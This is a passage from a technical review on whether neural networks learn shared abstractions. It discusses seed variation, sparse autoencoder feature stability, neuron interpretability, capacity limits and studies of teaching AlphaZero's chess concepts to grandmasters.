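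Yang and colleagues also compared the networks with brain scans of 102 adults learning the same language. All ten word-prediction networks matched the scans significantly, but only four of the ten networks that learned from labels did, even though the label-trained networks were at least as similar to one another as the word-prediction networks were. Researchers who trained only one network on labels could therefore have found either a significant match or none.

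The measured variation between runs depends on how the networks train. Park's city-map networks, for example, varied less between seeds when they learned several tasks. The measured variation also depends on the tool that extracts the features, since sparse autoencoders themselves give different results when trained with different seeds.

### Ten networks, 45 pairs

Ten networks form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because each network belongs to nine of them. One unusual network therefore affects all nine. In *PolyPythias*, two of the ten models at the largest size had sudden jumps in training error and ended up less accurate than the others. At least one of those two models appears in 17 of the 45 pairs.

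To see how much this matters, suppose the similarity between networks i and j is

sᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + aⱼ

where μ is the average similarity and aᵢ measures how much network i tends to resemble the others. Let these aᵢ be independent, with variance σ². Each network is in one fifth of the pairs, so the average over all pairs is μ plus one fifth of the sum of the aᵢ. Its variance is

10 · σ² / 25 = 0.4σ²

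Each pair has variance 2σ², so treating the 45 pairs as independent would give their mean a variance of 2σ²/45, or about 0.044σ². The true variance of the mean is nine times as large, so the margin of error should be three times as wide. With n networks, it should be wider by a factor of √(n − 1). Real similarities also include variation specific to each pair, which makes the correction smaller.

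One solution is to leave out one network at a time. For each network i, calculate the average similarity mᵢ over the 36 pairs that don't include it. If m̄ is the mean of these ten averages, the standard error is

√( (9/10) · Σᵢ (mᵢ − m̄)² )

Yang and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in how well the brain results agreed across seeds by leaving out one network at a time.

Comparisons that share a reference run aren't independent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between each run and the one with seed 0, so an unusual seed 0 would have distorted all nine comparisons. Mutlu's 20 pairs are independent because each network belongs to only one pair and each pair has its own starting weights.

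To test whether two training conditions produce different representations, an experimenter can shuffle the condition labels among whole networks and recalculate how much more alike networks are within conditions than between them. With three networks per condition, there are ten ways to divide the six networks into two groups of three, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.1. With four per condition, there are 35 ways, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.029.

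The number of independent observations also depends on the claim. Ten runs of one training recipe count as ten observations of how that recipe behaves with a new seed, but as only one observation for a claim about a wide variety of learners. An experimenter who can do 40 runs will therefore usually learn more about the hypothesis from ten recipes with four seeds each than from four recipes with ten seeds each.

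## Retraining the feature finder: instability in sparse autoencoders

Testing whether networks draw on one small pool of abstractions (claim 1a) requires comparing individual features. Experimenters usually find these features with a sparse autoencoder, which is itself a small network that starts from random weights. Two networks may therefore seem to have different features partly because their autoencoders differ. Training several autoencoders on the same unchanged network shows how much difference the autoencoders alone produce.

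### How a sparse autoencoder works

A layer of a language model may have a few thousand units, but the model seems to keep track of far more properties of a text than that. On the usual account, each property has its own direction in the layer's activity, and many of these directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover them. If h is the layer's activity at one token, the autoencoder computes

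z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, turns h into a much longer list z, and the function σ sets nearly all the entries of z to zero. The second line, the decoder, approximates h by adding up one direction for each nonzero entry. Each position in z is a feature. Its value shows how active the feature is, and the corresponding column of W_dec is the feature's direction. The full set of directions is the dictionary.

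Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping z sparse. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest entries of z. An older design, named ReLU after the function it uses for σ, instead penalizes the sum of the entries. Many dictionaries can rebuild the activity almost equally well, so the random starting weights influence which one training finds.

### Matching features across runs

The features come in no particular order, so feature 12 of one autoencoder may correspond to feature 9,000 of another. Researchers usually match them in three steps:

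1. Calculate the cosine of the angle between every direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
2. Pair the features one to one so that the cosines add up to as much as possible. A standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds this pairing.
3. Count a pair as shared if its cosine reaches a threshold, usually 0.7.

Chance matches are very unlikely at this threshold. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to any given direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with it. Chance matches are closer in fewer dimensions, and *PhysSAE* (2026) measures the chance level by matching two random dictionaries of the same size.

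Reusing a seed across autoencoders is a bigger danger. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind used a single seed for every autoencoder in the public Gemma Scope collection. An earlier study used that collection to match features between neighboring layers, and its positive results probably depend on the shared starting weights.

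### How many features match

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. With 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. With 32,768 features on a layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M, 42% were shared. Training more autoencoders increased the overlap only slowly. With nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

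Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a feature can have a clear meaning and still be missing from the next run. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words.

Two later studies varied the autoencoder. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, changed the number of features in dictionaries fitted to Gemini embeddings, the lists of numbers that one of Google's models uses to represent whole texts. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on large weights.

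| Study | Network | Features | Shared across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 512 | 91.8% |
| | | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| | | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, no penalty | 16,384 | under 2% |
| | Pythia-70M, weight penalty | about 1,700 still in use | about 35% |

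The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Peng and colleagues compared only the decoder directions, which is a more lenient test. But the range is wide enough to show that a match rate depends heavily on the autoencoder.

The larger dictionaries found many more features that a second run reproduced, with matches rising from 470 to 17,856, but they also found many more that it didn't, so the share that matched fell from 91.8% to 54.5%. Peng and colleagues also let each text use 64 features at the largest size and 32 at the smaller ones. This may account for some of the drop, because Paulo and Belrose found that raising this number lowers the overlap.

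The weight penalty raised the shared fraction more than tenfold, but it also left about 90% of the features unused. The number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from settling on a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,500 features might learn similar features.

Training time also affects the overlap. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used a stricter threshold of 0.9. Autoencoders with different starting weights grew more alike during training, reaching an overlap of 19.8% after about 200 million samples of activity. Two autoencoders with the same starting weights but different data orders drifted apart, to an overlap of 30.0%. Paulo and Belrose gave every run the same data in the same order, which probably made their features easier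 to match, as *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges about its own similar design. If they had varied the data order as well as the starting weights, their figure would probably have been below 30%.

### Which features come back

A match rate gives every feature equal weight, although some contribute far more than others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%.

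The researchers tested how much each group mattered by deleting features from the rebuilt activity and putting the result back into GPT-2. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features to make the comparison fair. Deleting the unstable features still worsened GPT-2's predictions much less than deleting the stable ones, and it kept the rebuilt activity closer to the original.

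Stable and unstable features also differed in what they detected. Typical unstable features detected the letters "Tro" or "wr" at the start of a word, while the stable ones included detectors for the phrase "no longer", reflexive pronouns, and words about peace and calm. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatically generated descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features.

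Stability also depends on the design of the autoencoder. In a TopK autoencoder, 11.8% of features were unstable, compared with 3.8% in a JumpReLU autoencoder, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature and rebuilt the activity equally accurately. ReLU autoencoders had almost no unstable features but rebuilt the activity less accurately. More training helped, but about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

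### Same subspace, different features

An unmatched feature may still lie in a part of the activity that both dictionaries cover. Suppose one dictionary contains two perpendicular directions of length 1, e₁ for a gear's rotation and e₂ for its temperature. A second dictionary describes the same plane with directions turned by 45 degrees, one of which is

(e₁ + e₂) / √2

Rotating the orthogonal directions e₁ and e₂ by 45° in their plane gives a new direction whose cosine with e₁ is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so it counts as a match at a threshold of 0.7. This is the worst case in a plane, because turning the pair further brings each new direction closer to the other original direction or its opposite. If the experimenter ignores signs, as Jedryszek and Crook did, no rotation within a plane can produce a mismatch at this threshold.

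In three dimensions this changes. Let e₃ be the direction for a third quantity, such as the gear's electric charge. The direction equally far from all three is

(e₁ + e₂ + e₃) / √3

and its cosine with each is 1/√3, or 0.58, so it counts as unmatched. If we turn the whole set of three directions halfway around this one, each new direction has a cosine of 0.67 with two of the old ones and −0.33 with the third. All three now count as unmatched, although they span exactly the same space and carry exactly the same information.

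The usual threshold is too lenient for claim 1b, since an even mixture of rotation and temperature passes as "the same feature". A threshold of 0.9 allows an angle of only about 26 degrees, so it would reject the mixture. For claim 1a, the usual threshold can be too strict, since two dictionaries may divide the same information differently and share no features.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs that this happens in GPT-2. The main directions along which one run's unstable features varied accounted for other runs' unstable features almost as well as for its own. The researchers conclude that the runs often produce different axes for the same region.

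That region is large, however. The unstable features effectively span between 59% and 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable features. A random 450-dimensional subspace would contain, on average, 59% (450/768) of the squared length of any direction. Reports of overlap between two subspaces should therefore include the level expected by chance.

Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show that crowding can cause instability. They built the data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 squeezed into a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run but recovered the 20 only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed much better than chance on the subspace those 20 share. As the researchers say, this does not show that crowding causes all the instability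 in real models.

Peng and colleagues explain instability differently. They assume that a network builds each representation from at most K features out of a fixed list, or dictionary, that any 2K of the feature directions are clearly independent, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They then prove that no other dictionary meeting the same independence condition can reproduce the representations exactly with as few features in total and as few per text. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many features for some texts. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, dictionaries that are too small still recover the most common features first. On this account, unstable features are mostly rare ones that larger dictionaries will eventually identify.

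If the assumptions hold, this is close to claim 1b for a single network. But three directions in one plane are never independent, so the theorem excludes the crowding that Gerasimov and colleagues propose.

The evidence is mixed. Peng and colleagues found that 73% of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary had matches in every larger one, up to 131,072 features, and that common features were more likely to persist. Gerasimov and colleagues found the unstable share in GPT-2's fourth layer fell from 22% to 9% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features, as the theory would suggest, but the share in Pythia-160M's seventh layer rose from 6% to 47%. Larger dictionaries may need more training, so an experimenter should increase training along with dictionary size before deciding that the extra features are arbitrary.

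### Dictionaries fitted to untrained networks

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that sparse autoencoders and similar tools can mislead researchers, because they yield plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. They compare this to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions. The researchers got this result because they tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

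Gerasimov and colleagues ran this control on GPT-2. They fitted the same kind of autoencoder to a copy of the model with random weights and asked a language model to describe the features. Many of the descriptions still accurately predicted when a feature would be active. An untrained network preserves much of the wording of its input (see the section on architecture), so an autoencoder can find features for particular words or letters even when the network has learned nothing.

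Stability did distinguish the two networks. Over a wide range of thresholds, the trained GPT-2 had a large group of stable features, while in the untrained copy this group collapsed and unstable features dominated. Both networks had the same architecture and processed the same kind of text, so neither the architecture nor the text explains the stable features by itself. Training must have given the network's activity some preferred directions. If all directions had been equally good, autoencoders trained from different seeds would not be expected to settle on the same ones.

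This modestly supports claim 1b within one network. It is not direct evidence of convergence between networks, because all 96 autoencoders were trained on activations from the same GPT-2. They could all find the same features even if no other network had them.

### Comparing two networks through an unstable tool

Two networks use different coordinates, so an experimenter can't compare the directions in their dictionaries. Peng and colleagues instead gave both networks the same texts and correlated the features' activity. They compared the Gemini embeddings with those of a Llama-based model from Nvidia, using 131,072 features for each. About 11,000 features, or 8%, had a correlation of at least 0.7 with a feature in the other model, and about 27,000, or 21%, had one of at least 0.5. The shared features included ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and trigonometric half-angle identities.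 Peng and colleagues suggest that networks may build on the same "platonic atoms".

Whether 8% is high or low depends on how many features two autoencoders of this size would share if both were trained on the same network. The seed comparison in the same study doesn't provide that figure, because it only covers autoencoders with up to 32,768 features and matches features by direction rather than by activity.

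The baseline for a match rate between networks is the match rate between two autoencoders trained on the same network. Suppose the second autoencoder finds 30% of the features that the first one found. If another network has 80% of the first network's features, and its autoencoder also has a 30% chance of finding each of them, the match rate between the networks will be 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. Taken alone, that figure would wrongly suggest that the networks have little in common. Low match rates are likely whether or not the networks share abstractions, so they are weak evidence against the hypothesis.

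Dividing 24% by 30% gives the right answer only if every feature is equally easy to find. The GPT-2 results show that some features reappear in almost every training run and others in almost none. It would be better to train several autoencoders on each network, keep the features that are stable within that network, and then look for matches in the other network. The experimenter should choose the stable features before seeing any comparison between networks, since the choice could otherwise favor agreement.

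High match rates can also mislead. Two untrained networks given the same texts may both have features that respond to the word "tariff" because the word is in the input. Matches between trained networks are weak evidence for shared abstractions unless untrained networks don't produce them under the same procedure. The GPT-2 control can't replace this untrained-network control, because it compared the directions in dictionaries from a single network.

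Two matched features may also affect the network differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many pairs have a high cosine similarity and how many pass a test of their effect on the output. In the vision model DINOv2, a larger share of pairs passed this test in layer 11 than in layer 6.

### Back to individual neurons

Another way to avoid depending on the autoencoder's seed is to study the network's own neurons, which need no fitting. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because a single one often seemed to respond to unrelated things, but in late 2026 several groups argued that abandoning them was a mistake.

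In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, treats each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits, and notes that the figure depends on what counts as one job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of a fellowship program at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

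Neurons may also describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do, according to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Larger models still need more neurons, however. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active at each token to predict almost as well as before. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

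A neuron that people can interpret is useful for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis only if other networks have a counterpart. The low match rates for GPT-2 neurons in the previous section are discouraging. Cammarata's account suggests one reason one-to-one matching might fail between networks of different sizes. A small network may have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has many neurons for particular kinds of car.

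Architecture also affects how many neurons are readable. Cammarata found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of an early image classifier, InceptionV1. With a changed architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were readable. Two networks could therefore represent the same things even if only one gives each thing its own neuron. Repeating the seed comparison on newer language models would show whether readable neurons are also shared across seeds, if it separated positive and negative activity and let a group of related neurons match a single one.

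## When learners disagree: limited capacity and partial learning

Two networks can have different features even when the method for finding them is perfectly reliable, because one network may never have learned what the other did. The same abstractions may be available to every learner, but each may learn a different subset. A learner may be too small to hold them all, or its training may have stopped too soon. Its sensors may barely register some of them, or its task may give it no use for them. In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth added that a learner can also be wrong about some things.

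### Three quantities and a limited number of bits

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, shows how such selections come about. It gives the smallest error a learner can achieve if it can store only so many bits about what it observes. Suppose a world consists of three independent quantities with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions and variances of 4, 1 and 0.25. A learner that stores R bits about a quantity with variance σ² can at best reduce its average squared error to

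D = σ² · 2^(−2R)

Half a bit per observation halves the error, and a full bit cuts it to a quarter. A learner can use a fraction of a bit per observation by encoding many observations together.

A learner with a fixed budget has to divide its bits among the quantities. If it counts errors in quantity i with a weight wᵢ, the best division is

Rᵢ = max(0, ½ · log₂(wᵢσᵢ² / θ))

A quantity gets bits only when its weighted variance, wᵢσᵢ², exceeds a threshold θ. This threshold is the same for every quantity and falls as the budget grows.

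Learner A weights all errors equally, so its weighted variances are 4, 1 and 0.25. Learner B weights errors in the second quantity eight times as heavily, so its weighted variances are 4, 8 and 0.25. If each has half a bit of capacity, A's threshold is 2 and B's is 4, so A uses all its capacity on the first quantity and B uses all of its on the second. CKA between them would be 0, although both learned from the same world and each allocated its capacity optimally for its own weights.

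With two bits each, learner A uses 1.5 bits for quantity one and 0.5 for quantity two, while learner B uses 0.75 and 1.25 bits, respectively. Both learners now encode the same two quantities.

| Bits per learner | A encodes | B encodes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | One | Two |
| 0.5 to 1 | One | One and two |
| 1 to 3 | One and two | One and two |
| 3 to 4.5 | All three | One and two |
| Above 4.5 | All three | All three |

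The overlap grows with capacity, but not at every step. Between 3 and 4.5 bits, A encodes quantity three and B doesn't, so they differ again. A learner with more capacity can therefore lack a quantity that a smaller one encodes, as when B has 4 bits and A has 3.5. The learner with more bits is certain to encode everything the other does only if both have the same weights.

Poor sensors have a similar effect to different weights. If A's sensor adds noise with a variance of 28 to quantity one, A's best estimate of that quantity has a variance of only 0.5. With half a bit of capacity, A would encode quantity two instead.

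### What a failure of discreteness would look like

In this example the learners choose from a list of three quantities, as claim 1b (that the set of abstractions is roughly discrete) requires. But that result is built into the example, because the weights treat each quantity separately. A learner that needed only the sum of the first two quantities would encode the sum.

If all three quantities now have a variance of 1 and a weight of 1, rotating the axes produces three new quantities that are also independent, with the same variance and weight, so nothing distinguishes the original three. A learner with half a bit of capacity would do best to spread it evenly, and the result would be the same whichever axes were used.

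Suppose each learner has a single hidden unit, so it can store only one number. Every direction in the three-dimensional space is then equally good, and learners with different seeds would learn directions spread across the whole space. Each new learner would add a new mixture of features, so the number of distinct mixtures would never level off.

In this world, two learners with one unit each would have an average CKA of 1/3. With two uncorrelated, equally strong units each, the average would be 2/3, and with three it would be 1. Agreement rises with capacity here too, because the learners' representations must overlap more as units are added. Their individual units would still be arbitrary mixtures even at a CKA of 1.

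Comparing individual features would distinguish the two worlds. If the variances are unequal, any feature A learns and any feature B learns are either the same quantity or unrelated. If the variances are equal, the absolute cosine between two learners' individual features is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so 30% of pairs would pass the usual threshold of 0.7.

Real cases may lie between these extremes. If the variances were 1.1, 1 and 0.9, the original axes would be only slightly better than others, and a little noise in training could turn the features away from them. One commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* described the strong form of the hypothesis as the claim that how easy things are to abstract is "very punctuated". In the example, this would mean large gaps between the weighted variances.

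### Three predictions that can fail

Limited capacity is one of the excuses that, as Harwood objected, could protect the hypothesis from any disagreement. But it also makes predictions, and an experimenter can hold a defender to them:

1. Overlap between learners should rise with their capability.
2. The concepts of weaker learners should be subsets of those of stronger ones.
3. A capable learner that lacks a concept should pick it up from a few examples.

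Each of the three needs a condition. The first requires measuring capability by performance and using inputs that the learners can handle, because language models can also agree more on problems that most of them fail. The second holds strictly only for learners with the same goals and sensors, as A and B show. The third is the teaching test for claim 1c, so "few" means few compared with what an arbitrary concept of the same complexity would need.

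### Does overlap rise with capability?

Early studies of image classifiers fit the first prediction. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) compared networks with different seeds by finding the combinations of units that matched best. Wider networks reached more similar solutions, and the correlation between test accuracy and the distance between networks was −0.96. Having more units to match didn't explain the wider networks' greater similarity, because the study compared random sets of 128 filters from each network's last layer.

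*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) found the same trend with CKA. As width increased, the similarity between networks' early layers levelled off sooner than the similarity between their later layers. We would expect this if there are only a few simple features to find and even a narrow layer has room for them. Early layers were also similar in networks trained on different datasets, while later layers were not.

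However, wider networks can agree more without having learned better. Even wide layers with random weights resemble one another, which *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* attributes to the law of large numbers. In the 2018 study, the wider networks were also more accurate, so the correlation between accuracy and agreement doesn't show whether width or accuracy made the networks agree.

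Extra capacity can make part of a network less like copies trained from other random seeds, which doesn't fit the explanation that learners disagree because their capacity is limited. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found that very wide or deep networks develop a block structure, a long run of layers with nearly the same representation. These blocks differed greatly between seeds, while layers outside them showed some similarity. The smaller network had no block, and its layers were about as similar across seeds as within one network. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the large networks had more capacity than their data required, so nothing determined what the extra layers should represent. If so, the blocks should shrink or become more alike across seeds when the same networks train on more varied data.

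Two newer studies separate capability from size more clearly. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) examined networks trained on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Their representations became more similar as the networks got better at decoding a set of EEG markers, and the study emphasizes that they converged with capability, not scale. In one family of EEG networks, the raw neighbor score with a vision model rose with size, but much of this came from slow changes over time. The study measured this baseline by shifting one series against the other, and after subtracting it, the score no longer rose consistently with size.

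The other study, by Gröger and colleagues, extended their calibrated comparison to video. The neighbor score between video and language models rose clearly only with the two larger video models. The smaller ones seemed to limit agreement however large the language model was, as expected from the three-quantity example, since two learners can't share more than the weaker one has learned.

The two studies differ on which kind of agreement grows. Gröger and colleagues found that the trend persisted in local neighborhoods but mostly disappeared from CKA, which measures similarity in overall arrangement. In *The Platonic Brain*, agreement between EEG and language models on overall arrangement rose strongly with capability, but agreement on neighborhoods showed no consistent trend.

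*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes work in which larger language models predicted people's brain activity better, with performance growing as the logarithm of model size. Larger models also supply more numbers from which to make the prediction, and one of the reviewed studies tested whether that explains the improvement.

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the first prediction. It compared three families of language models, Pythia, Mamba and RWKV, all trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. The share of common neighbors between families grew with scale, as predicted. But at about 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia could retrieve a fact from early in a long text 34.5% of the time, while Mamba could do so 5% of the time and RWKV never could.

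Across 74 pairs from different families, pairs with a wider gap in this skill were more alike, with a correlation of 0.48 between alignment and the gap, and 0.30 after the study accounted for size. If overlap depended on capability, they should have been less alike. A defender of the hypothesis can point out that this is a single skill, and that Pythia can look back at every earlier token while the other two compress the past into a memory of fixed size. This could limit retrieval without changing how the models represent what they have just read. But anyone who makes that argument has to accept that high alignment doesn't show that two learners can do the same things.

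### What do limited learners share?

In the three-quantity world, a learner that weights errors equally starts with the quantity that varies most. If language models do something similar, they should agree on broad distinctions before fine ones. Wu and Khosla (2026) found such a pattern in 16 models in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*. They ranked the distances between sentences in each model and correlated the rankings across models. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but fell to about 0.10 when they counted only pairs within the smallest neighborhoods, which each held half a percent of the sentences.

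Part of the drop may be noise, which has a larger effect when the true differences are small. Wu and Khosla also didn't check whether the fine distinctions catch up as models improve, so their result is consistent with the capacity explanation but isn't a test of it.

A further test changed the sentences that one model received. Swapping roles, so that "The president advised the doctor" became "The doctor advised the president", hardly affected the agreement between the models. Adding or removing a negation cut it from 0.43 to 0.18. Much of what the models share on these sentences is therefore which words are present, plus some of the logic. Agreement was still 0.31 for lists of invented words, which had no meaning to share.

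### Are weaker learners' concepts subsets of stronger learners'?

If every network learned skills in the same order, a network that stopped training early would always have a subset of the skills of one that trained for longer. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested this on ten language models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. They made 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word, converting it to upper case or naming a country's capital. They recorded when in training each model's accuracy on each task first passed 80%.

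The orders were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. The lowest value, 0.64, was between the largest and smallest models. Two models trained on very different mixtures of code and ordinary text had a correlation of 0.87. Copying came first, then changes of case and word form, then translation, and finally the more difficult and composite tasks.

This fits the second prediction well, though not perfectly. Agreement dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues set each model's threshold relative to its own best score. They argue that a weak model can pass such a threshold without being able to do the task, which seems a fair reason to prefer fixed thresholds.

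The results for tasks that combined two others are harder to interpret. A model that can turn "run" into "RUNNING" should already be able to form "running" and to write in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the model learned the combined task no earlier than either part, but in 19 it learned the combined task before one part, and in 3 before both. Those 3 cases all involved giving a word's first letter. A model may have been able to use a skill before it could pass the separate test for it. The common order could also reflect how often web text uses each skill, since all ten models learned to predict such text.

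Training doesn't always bring a concept closer to its final form. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) studied networks that see objects with a shape and a color. They measured whether the direction that separates squares from circles is the same for red objects as for blue ones, with a score of 1 for identical directions. In a deep convolutional network, the score moved up and down during training and leveled off well below 1. A network whose training stopped early could therefore represent shape more consistently across colors than one trained for longer.

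For a simplified linear network, they proved what the score will be at the end of training:

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

Here νₓ measures how strongly shape and color are entangled in the inputs, relative to the signal for shape alone, and ν_y measures the same for the correct outputs. If both are 0.25, the score ends at 0.6, however long training continues. If either is zero, it ends at 1. A defender of the hypothesis who blames a blurred concept on too little training is therefore also making a claim about the data, which may be false.

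The subset prediction fits individual test items less well than it fits the order of skills. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) looked for questions on which a larger model does worse than a smaller one. Individual answers are noisy, so the study used models pretrained specifically to separate real differences from luck. It still concluded that larger models are not better on every item.

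However, a model can fail an item and still have the concept it tests. *SURGE* (2025), which tests how well language models predict what a program will do, describes a 14-billion-parameter model that did worse on some tasks than a 0.5-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger model reasoned at greater length but often misjudged details such as a "less than or equal to" condition, while the smaller model's less detailed reasoning captured the code's core logic. Experimenters should therefore test each concept with many items and in several formats.

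Comparing networks with animals and children tests the prediction on more varied learners. In *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025) gave three matching tasks to over 200 pretrained networks, macaques, children and adults in the United States, and the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of Bolivia. In each task, the learner chose the picture that matched a sample. The first task tested similarity of appearance and meaning, the second the regularity of shapes, and the third relations between objects.

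As the tasks became more abstract, both the networks' and the monkeys' choices moved further from those of human adults. The networks' representations still shared structure with those of all the human groups. We would expect roughly this if networks and monkeys have only the more concrete part of a common set of abstractions.

Two weaker learners can both differ from adults without resembling each other. The subset prediction requires their wrong choices to follow some simpler concept that adults also have, such as matching by color. It would count against the prediction if the networks grouped the pictures consistently but in a way no adult could learn to recognize. Scale, architecture, training method and the use of language all affected how human-like the networks were.

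In at least one case, limited capacity does seem to explain why learners disagreed. Some cognitive scientists had concluded that neural networks lack people's ability to handle abstract structure in geometry, and that this ability depends on symbols in the human mind. *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks* (Campbell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) disputed this by showing human-like geometric abstraction in large pretrained models.

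None of these studies compares the features inside a weak learner with those inside a strong one, but a method that Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) used in *SharedSAE* could. They trained one sparse autoencoder for four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but they shared one list of features. The shared list accounted for 80.3% of the variation in the models' activity on average, compared with 83.1% for separate autoencoders.

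Training pushed the models towards shared features by rewarding features from one model that could reconstruct another's activity. Still, when each model later selected features by itself, all four used most of the features about equally. This supports claim 1a, that learners draw on one pool of features, but the models were too similar in size to test whether small models use only a subset of that pool.

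Ognev and colleagues can also attach a new model without changing the list of features. An experimenter could build the list from large models and attach a small one, then do the reverse. If the subset prediction is right, the large models' list should describe the small model almost as well as its own list would, while the small models' list should leave much more of the large model unexplained. Attaching an untrained model would show how much of the fit depends on learning.

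### Teaching a missing concept

The third prediction is the most demanding, because it requires a learner to acquire something it lacks. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested it with chess in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, and it plays better than any person. The researchers looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

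To find a concept, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with weaker lines it had considered, and searched for a direction in its activity that was stronger along the chosen line at every move. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and rejected directions that human games could account for as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

They also required each concept to be teachable to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. The researchers trained it on example positions and tested it on new ones. Students trained on examples of the concept improved much more on it than students trained the same way on random positions. Fifty passes through a small set of the concept's examples brought students to a level that would have taken 10,000 to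 100,000 rounds of self-play.

That is good evidence that the student learned quickly, but it had the same architecture as its teacher and much of the same history. The experiment with grandmasters tests whether very different learners can pick up the concepts. Each grandmaster solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then solved new ones, with four puzzles per concept at each stage.

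| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

With 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, these percentages correspond to a rise from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. Everyone improved after only a few examples, as the capacity explanation predicts. The concepts also came from a learner that had never seen a human game, which removes one of the main confounds.

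Two problems weaken this result. First, there was no comparison group of players who studied AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions, as there was for the network students. The grandmasters might therefore have improved because they learned AlphaZero's general style, or because the new puzzles were easier. Second, 97.6% of the candidate concepts dropped out at the teachability stage. Schut and colleagues attribute that figure to how they chose the student, so it doesn't show that nearly all of the concepts were impossible to teach. However, we can't use the study to estimate what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

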